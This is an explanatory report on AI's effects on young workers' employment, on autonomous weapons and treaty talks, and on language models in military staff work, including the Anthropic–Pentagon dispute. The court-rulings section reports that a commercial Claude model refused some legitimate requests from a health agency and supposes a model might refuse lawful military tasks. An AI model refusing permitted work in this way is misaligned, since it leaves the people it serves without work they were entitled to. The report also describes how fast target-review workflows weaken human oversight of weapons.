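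The August 2026 revision relies less on the within-firm comparison. About 30% of the payroll records lack a job title. After the team improved how it fills these gaps and matches occupations to scores, the within-firm estimates changed more than the simple ones. They still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms the sample includes. The 13%, 16% and 19% therefore don't form a single series. On the simple measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a slower increase than the headlines suggest.

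ADP's sample also has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment at ADP's clients grew 13 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at more than 20 points, but differ in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the discrepancy, but it would be unwise to apply the 19% to the whole American economy.

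### Chatbot users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who used AI, which the Stanford team lacked. In late 2024, they worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

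Workers who used chatbots earned 4% to 9% more than similar workers who did not, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how users' and non-users' earnings had changed since November 2022. The difference was close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. It was also close to zero for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

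Early-career employment in several exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too. But the share of young staff had fallen no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. The estimate rules out a difference of more than about 0.33 percentage points. About 43% of workplaces encouraged use, so chatbots would have lowered the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from around 8%, so adoption by employers explains less than a quarter of the fall, and possibly none of it.

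### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. They disagree about whether AI is the cause.

The choice of country probably explains little of the disagreement, since Danish firms can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones and Danish workers adopted chatbots about as fast. The period matters more, because the Danish records stop at the end of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and the American within-firm estimates had only begun to show a clear decline that year. But the simple American gap was already large by then, so the dates can't explain all of the disagreement.

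The two studies also measured different things. Everyone in the Danish survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so its earnings results leave out graduates who had not been hired. The Danish comparison of workplaces does cover hiring, so it is the better match for the payroll study.

The most important difference is that the Danish study compares firms by whether they have adopted AI, while the payroll study compares occupations by how exposed they are to it. A law firm with no chatbots might stop recruiting trainees because its partners expect to need fewer in three years. The Danish study would count it as a firm that has not adopted AI, so its missing trainees would make the adopters look better. In the payroll study, the trainees would belong to an exposed occupation, so their absence would add to the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that hiring decisions made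 in anticipation of AI would push their estimate towards zero. But exposure scores also pick up anything else that happens to office work. If a new tax law made young accountants harder to place, a study based on these scores would count that as an effect of AI.

Employment of the most exposed young workers in ADP's records fell by about 19% in the American states with the heaviest use of Claude, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This pattern is consistent with AI use reducing employment, but these states also differ in many other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

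Other research from 2026 is also divided. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the Census Bureau economist Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records. Fairlie and Wu found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Including them raised the unemployment rate by almost two percentage points, which was not significantly more than in earlier summers. Both findings could be right, because a computing graduate who takes a restaurant job is not working in an exposed occupation but is not unemployed either.

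### Rival explanations

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to isolate because other things were changing when it was released. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates eight months earlier, technology firms thought they had hired too many people during the pandemic, and many offices had only recently settled into remote work. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calls the timing of the fall in employment among young, exposed workers somewhat surprising, because models could do so little in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, also think the timing is a problem for the view that AI is displacing workers.

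The Stanford team tested several of these explanations by adjusting for them. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
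| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. High rates hit construction hardest, and construction workers are among the least exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. This rebuttal is good but incomplete, because the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020, mainly reflects goods-producing industries, and does not distinguish young workers from old ones.

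The gap hardly shrinks when the researchers leave out technology firms, as it should if overhiring by those firms were the cause. Leaving out computer occupations makes no real difference either. The same test counts against a tax explanation. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. This made programmers more expensive, but it can't explain a fall in employment among receptionists.

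Remote work is an alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss. Managers may prefer not to train beginners they rarely meet, and chatbots can often help with the jobs that people can do from home. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and nobody has yet explained which data set is misleading. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

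Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree weakens the result most, cutting the gap by half or more. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Schooling suffered during the pandemic, so employers may find recent graduates less well prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the adjustment may remove part of the effect they want to measure, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. Both explanations are possible, and the data can't easily separate them, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. But among occupations that employ few graduates, the most exposed still declined while the least exposed grew, which poor schooling at universities would not explain.

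Some exposed jobs were also in decline before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in these occupations had boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and waiters could not. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. The other 17 came later and took employment well below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal does not explain them.

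No other explanation accounts for the whole pattern alone, but several together might account for most of it. AI is a plausible cause of some of the fall, particularly since 2024, but these data don't show how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" rather than causal estimates.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers' own explanations for job cuts give a count of jobs lost to AI, though not a very reliable one. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. According to its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), employers announced 75,321 cuts in total in November 2026 and 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

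By contrast, the cuts that employers attribute to AI have risen. Employers attributed 20,992 of November's cuts to AI, and 142,393 of the cuts from January to November, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The January to November figure is 21% of the year's total and 160% more than a year earlier. Since Challenger began tracking this reason in 2023, employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI. The firm's Andy Challenger said that "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies" now give AI as a reason, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

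The year's figure averages about 13,000 jobs a month, a tiny part of ordinary turnover. November's count was more than 16 times October's, which suggests that a few large announcements determine the monthly total. A count of announcements can also put years of planned cuts into one month. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

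Employers have reasons to exaggerate the role of AI. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or has poor sales. A firm may also dismiss staff to pay for data centres, so that people lose their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast, which is whether a plan for such cuts names the work AI will change. An insurer that can say which claims a model now handles, and how many people used to handle them, is more believable than one that mentions "an AI-first future".

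But the count can also be too low. A company that fears bad publicity may call the same cuts a restructuring. A magazine that stops buying illustrations from freelancers doesn't announce a layoff. Most importantly, if the change comes through reduced hiring, as the payroll study suggests, a count of layoffs would miss nearly all of it, even if employers reported their reasons honestly.

### What students expect

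Fewer Americans are choosing to study computer science. This is better evidence of what students and their parents expect than of AI destroying programmers' jobs, though many people treat it as further proof of that. Someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will look for work in 2030, so the choice depends on a guess about the job market then. The guess may be a good one, but students base it on the same news reports and forecasts as everyone else. A student might also avoid the subject because an older friend can't find a job, whether or not AI is the reason.

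The fall in enrolment will make later statistics harder to interpret. With fewer computing graduates, fewer people in their early twenties will work as programmers, even if firms want to hire them. A shortage of applicants would look much like a shortage of jobs in the payroll data. Starting pay should help tell them apart, because firms competing for scarce beginners have to offer more.

### If the losses spread

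Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change in their employment barely affects the total. A similar fall at every age would show clearly in the national totals and in the Budget Lab's measure of the mix of occupations. If exposed occupations make up half of all American jobs, and employment in them fell by 11%, as it has for the youngest workers, about 9 million jobs would be lost. If everyone affected kept looking for work and found none, unemployment would rise close to the range that Dario Amodei predicted.

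The next age group, workers aged 26 to 30, shows faint signs of a gap. Employment in this group grew about 5 to 7 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, though only the larger estimate is statistically significant. The gap may reflect younger workers ageing into the group rather than AI starting to affect people with more experience. A person who was 23 when ChatGPT appeared was 26 or 27 by June 2026, so the beginners whom firms didn't hire in 2023 are now missing from the older group. The gap could keep moving into older age groups for decades, even if no experienced worker lost a job.

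A rise in dismissals of experienced staff would be much stronger evidence that the losses were spreading. ADP's records show no such rise, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims that layoffs have been higher among graduates in exposed occupations.

Even if job losses remain limited to beginners, they will eventually affect employers. Senior accountants have usually spent years doing the simple work that firms now give to models. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money at first and can recruit senior staff from competitors for a while, but it will struggle to find them if its competitors have also stopped hiring juniors. Unless models can do the senior work by then, firms will be short of people who can check the models' output.

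## Are there autonomous military forces?

No army has publicly shown a unit that carries out whole missions, including attacks, without human direction. Some weapons can select their own targets, and a few may already have done so in war, but the best-documented autonomy is more limited. A soldier marks a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. That software uses image recognition and navigation, not a language model.

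### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A weapon that doesn't need an operator's approval to attack still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and call off the attack.

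A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. The operator may select a specific group of targets but not a whole type. A drone is semi-autonomous if a soldier sends it after three particular tanks on a road. The same drone is autonomous if the soldier sends it to attack any tank of a certain model in the next valley.

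Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that some weapons could act fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how soldiers use them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, adopted a similar definition in 2021. It covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when something matches a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. The user doesn't choose the specific target and may not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. A landmine fits this definition, with the weight of a footstep as its target profile. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines and cyber weapons.

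China has proposed a far narrower definition. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, its diplomats described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to extend its abilities by learning. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as the Washington think tank CSIS explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* before the policy's 2023 revision. The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before soldiers use them. Weapons that defend bases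 and crewed ships against incoming missiles are exempt if an operator supervises them. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones for years. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the 2023 wording may not last.

### One strike from search to impact

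Suppose a drone crew wants to destroy an armoured vehicle hidden in a wood. People describe the crew as in, on or out of the loop, depending on who makes the decisions.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wood and launching the drone | Person | Person | Person |
| Searching and spotting a possible vehicle | Person or software | Software | Software |
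| Deciding that this is the target, and not the tractor beside it | Person | Software | Software |
| Deciding to attack | Person | Software, unless a person stops it in time | Software |
| Steering the final approach | Person or software | Software, while a person can still abort | Software |
| Hitting the target | Nobody can intervene | Nobody can intervene | Nobody can intervene |

A person decides to launch in every column. As one moves to the right, that person knows less about what the drone will hit.

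A human on the loop provides little oversight without time to think. If one person supervises 20 drones and each picks a target every five minutes, that person has 15 seconds on average to check each attack. The supervisor also needs a working radio link, which the enemy will try to jam.

### Why a weapon is not a force

American warships have carried a gun called Phalanx since about 1980. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile by radar, assesses the threat from the missile's speed and course, and fires without human approval. It is an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks targets on its own, but the crew still decides where to sail and whom to fight.

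A military force does much more than hit targets. To take a village, someone has to decide that the village matters, scout it, choose a route, clear the mines, and change the plan if a bridge is down. Afterwards, someone has to hold the village, deal with prisoners and civilians, and keep batteries and ammunition coming. A force that left all these decisions to people would still be fighting under human direction, even if software controlled every shot.

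"Unmanned" is also different from "autonomous". A robot with a machine gun may have no soldier within five kilometres and still depend on a person with a joystick for every movement.

### Guidance in the last few hundred metres

Most small attack drones in Ukraine fly under remote control. Pilots often lose contact in the final seconds because jamming tends to be worst near the target, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. With a guidance kit, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it across video frames and steers the drone towards it, even after the link fails.

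Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A unit would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten, which explains why armies are eager to get the navigation kits. The navigation models are small because they have to run on a cheap chip inside the drone.

The drone is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because a person selected the target. But once the link fails, the pilot can't cancel the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank.

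The kits had spread by 2025, although most drones still flew without them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company Auterion would supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine was building millions of drones a year at the time. Both sides also avoid jamming without autonomy by flying drones that trail a long optical fibre, through which the pilot can steer until impact.

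### Assaults without infantry

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade announced that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, using only ground robots and flying drones. Some of the robots carried machine guns, and others laid or cleared mines. In July 2025 the Third Assault Brigade announced that its drones and ground robots had made Russian soldiers surrender without any Ukrainian infantry taking part.

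These events are poor evidence of autonomy, though they are important for understanding how few soldiers an attack needs at the front. Operators steered the machines from a distance, and commanders planned the assaults. The accounts also come from the brigades themselves, which recruit and raise money partly on their reputation for new technology.

### Drones that may have chosen their own targets

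The best-known early case predates ChatGPT. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya reported that in 2020 forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish whether any drone had chosen a target on its own, or whether anyone died as a result.

In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone, which can recognise 64 kinds of Russian military equipment, had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. No one outside the company confirmed the attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets by itself. It navigates without satellite navigation by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground. Ukrainian specialists had wrecks to examine, which are good evidence of what the drone contains but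 weaker evidence of how Russian crews use it.

In all three cases, any choice the drone made came from software that matches images to categories of target. Activists at the November 2026 talks in Geneva gave a similar picture, saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflict zones but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This is more persuasive than the same statement from a government would be, because people campaigning for a ban have an incentive to emphasise how far the weapons have spread.

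### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide the work among themselves. Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times by September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported. A typical swarm had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. Soldiers chose the target area, and the drones worked out their routes and which of them would strike first.

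Software that coordinates drones is a step towards an autonomous force, because a sergeant would do that job in an ordinary unit. But bombing a place that soldiers have picked, as the three drones did, is a small part of a mission. The software also solves a narrow problem of timing and geometry, which doesn't require general intelligence.

### American and Chinese programmes

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, its first big attempt to buy autonomous weapons in bulk. It promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The US Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside piloted fighters. The first prototypes flew in 2025, and the Air Force says a person will decide when the jets use their weapons.

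On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Its approved mission, quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, is more modest than the name suggests and is largely about building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. Under the memo, the armed services must create career fields in robotics, and the command will be led by a four-star officer and must start work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

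China displayed uncrewed aircraft, robot submarines and armed "robot wolves" at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. If each drone picked a target every five minutes, that soldier would have about 1.5 seconds to check each attack. Governments choose what to show at parades and in televised tests, and it is hard to tell how well the drones would work against an enemy that jams them.

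Language models have begun to appear in peripheral roles in these programmes. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek models, though it is for support work rather than attack. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm.

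A demonstration by the American company Scout AI, which Wired described in February 2026, came closest to the autonomous military force people imagine. A person typed an order to destroy a blue truck near an airfield, a large model turned the order into a plan, and smaller models controlled a ground vehicle and two drones. The drones found the truck and blew it up. A language model helped run the attack from start to finish, but a person had chosen the target, and the attack took place on a test range with no enemy fire.

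Whether developers will allow such uses is a separate dispute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated. The Pentagon evidently wanted to keep the option open, but that doesn't show that a language model has picked a target in war.

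### Has autonomous war begun?

People who say autonomous military forces already exist usually mean that the first autonomous weapons do. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or even to build. On this view, how often armies have used them so far matters little, because anyone with a camera, a chip and some explosives could copy the design.

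CSIS proposes focusing on the software that links sensors, targets and weapons instead of on the drone, and treating that software as a weapon system in its own right. Even when a person approves every strike, software may have drawn up the list, so decisions could pass to machines without any change in the drones. This is a good reason to ask what the person approving the strikes knows, but it doesn't make the force autonomous as long as that person can refuse and sometimes does.

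NPR says people remain in control "for now", if very remotely, and describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous. Drones can do terrible harm even with a person in control. According to the United Nations, they caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems, because one is talking about weapons and the other mostly about who directs the war. The facts are hard to check. A video of an explosion looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and the two kinds of strike may differ only in a software setting. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate their products' autonomy, and governments to play it down. It is therefore quite plausible that a handful of autonomous strikes have gone unreported, but an autonomous force would be much harder to hide, because it would have to move, resupply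 and fight for days without orders.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, the chair said the experts had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, confirmed that the laws of war apply to them, and included requirements for human judgment and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted each country to decide how to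 exercise human control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate interpreted the text as not requiring constant, direct human control.

By August more than 70 countries, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The 66 are just over half the membership, which would be enough to win a vote, but decisions require consensus. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations.

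The members met in Geneva from 16 November. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They will work for two more years, until 2028, on a possible agreement that may or may not be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026, and the ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year.

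The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while one campaigner called it a "nothing burger". Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that some senior American officials have argued that their country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A binding treaty could in principle remove that reason, but only if countries could check whether others were obeying it, which is much harder for a ban on a software setting than for a ban on a missile.

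## What language models do for armed forces

Armed forces use language models mainly for staff work, such as summarising reports, drafting plans and suggesting which targets to look at first. The models run in offices and headquarters, not in Ukraine's small attack drones, which rely on image recognition. Language models can still add to military power, because an army that finds and checks targets faster can strike more of them.

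### Reading, planning and paperwork

The best-documented case is that of American intelligence and defence agencies, which began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. For example, a planner might ask for three ways to supply a base if a port closes, then correct the model's draft.

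Claude's most important known military use was in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that helps officers analyse intelligence and choose targets. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March 2026 that several of Maven's workflows depended on Claude. Maven suggested and ranked targets in real time during the American campaign in Iran, according to Washington Post sources cited by McNamee.

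Office use is much wider. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service for its staff, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov. That figure doesn't show how useful they find it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes one official who won't look at staff work that hasn't been through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil couldn't build agents or work inside an inbox.

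### From intelligence report to approved strike

Suppose a headquarters wants to find the launchers that fired missiles at it last night. The Pentagon doesn't publish Maven's procedures in detail, but a simplified version of such a search might run like this:

1. Satellites, drones and intercepted calls supply images and text. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like launchers.
2. A language model reads the reports about each location and writes a short summary. It might mention that a long truck entered a warehouse at 2 a.m.
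3. The software ranks the possible targets by how dangerous they seem and how soon they may move.
4. An analyst checks the entries at the top of the list.
5. A commander, usually with legal advice, approves or rejects each strike.

A person makes the decision, but bases it on what the software has selected. If the summary leaves out a report that families are sheltering in a warehouse, the commander may approve a strike they would have rejected after reading the full file. Someone would have to read the original reports to find the omission, and the summary was meant to save that work.

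With language models, the American military could process five times as many targets a day, according to GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's work on Maven. Processing a target doesn't mean attacking it, but somebody still has to check it. If the same analysts used to spend an hour on each target, they would now have 12 minutes.

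Suppose that 5% of the entries are wrong, and that analysts catch 80% of the errors when they have an hour but only 50% when they have 12 minutes. At 100 targets a day, there are 5 errors, and 1 gets through. At 500 targets, there are 25 errors, and 12 or 13 get through. Five times as many targets would then produce about twelve times as many undetected errors, even though a person had approved every target.

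Something like this may have happened in Gaza with software that was not a language model. For *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examine each target independently.

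A high approval rate doesn't prove that approval is a formality, because the list might contain few mistakes. An army could test the reviewers by slipping known mistakes into the list and counting how many they reject.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

Anthropic's contracts never allowed the American military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

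In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use AI for either purpose, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). It objected to a supplier setting the limits. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said it was often unclear what would count as surveillance or autonomy, and that negotiating each case with a company was unworkable. This worry is reasonable, because a drone that tracks a tank after a soldier has marked it is semi-autonomous under Pentagon policy, but a supplier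 might classify it differently.

Anthropic replied that a "lawful" standard for surveillance protects people too little when the law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a model could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Amodei didn't object in principle to fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to help make them more reliable, but the Pentagon didn't accept.

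### The blacklisting

The dispute came to a head within two weeks:

- 24 February 2026: Hegseth praises Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Amodei and gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he will either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to force it to supply Claude without limits.
- 26 February: Amodei refuses. He calls the threats contradictory, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats Claude as essential to it.
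- 27 February: President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announces the supply-chain designation and bars military contractors from doing any business with the company.
- 4 March: Anthropic receives the formal designation. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emails him that "we are very close here" on a contract.
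- 9 March: Anthropic sues in two courts, because Hegseth has used two different laws.

One of those laws defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company. He argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label could affect only the use of Claude in military contracts, not everything a military contractor does. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers agreed the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

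### Two rulings

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most points. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She struck down one of the two designations and Hegseth's order to contractors, and stopped agencies from enforcing Trump's ban. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

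Her reasoning relied heavily on how Claude works. The Pentagon had warned in a four-page risk memo that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. But a deployed model doesn't change, Anthropic can't access it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also kept discussing working with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos.

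The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend that designation during "an active military conflict". The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

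The evidence in San Francisco makes deliberate sabotage hard to believe, but a refusal is more plausible. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American health agency. Anthropic and the agency fixed the problem. The military had its own version, but a model trained to avoid causing harm could still refuse a legitimate military task that nobody had thought to test.

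Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon also tried to stop its contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

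On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the surviving designation keeps Anthropic out of military contracts.

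### What other companies accepted

OpenAI's Sam Altman said on 27 February that he shared Anthropic's limits, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract permits use for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

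This protects less than it seems to, because Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can change that policy. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal post, and later apologised for the tone. OpenAI could reply that it kept some influence over how the military uses its models, while Anthropic lost its own.

By September Maven's users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead of Claude. Michael told reporters that the users liked ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster, though he is hardly neutral as Anthropic's opponent in the dispute. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one company's model. According to South Korea's inews24, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its original target. Palantir's technology chief said the change had made no difference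 to operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but Palantir sells the platform and has reason to say so.

Anthropic's refusal therefore changed which models the American military uses, but not whether it uses them.

### Models as leaders in simulated crises

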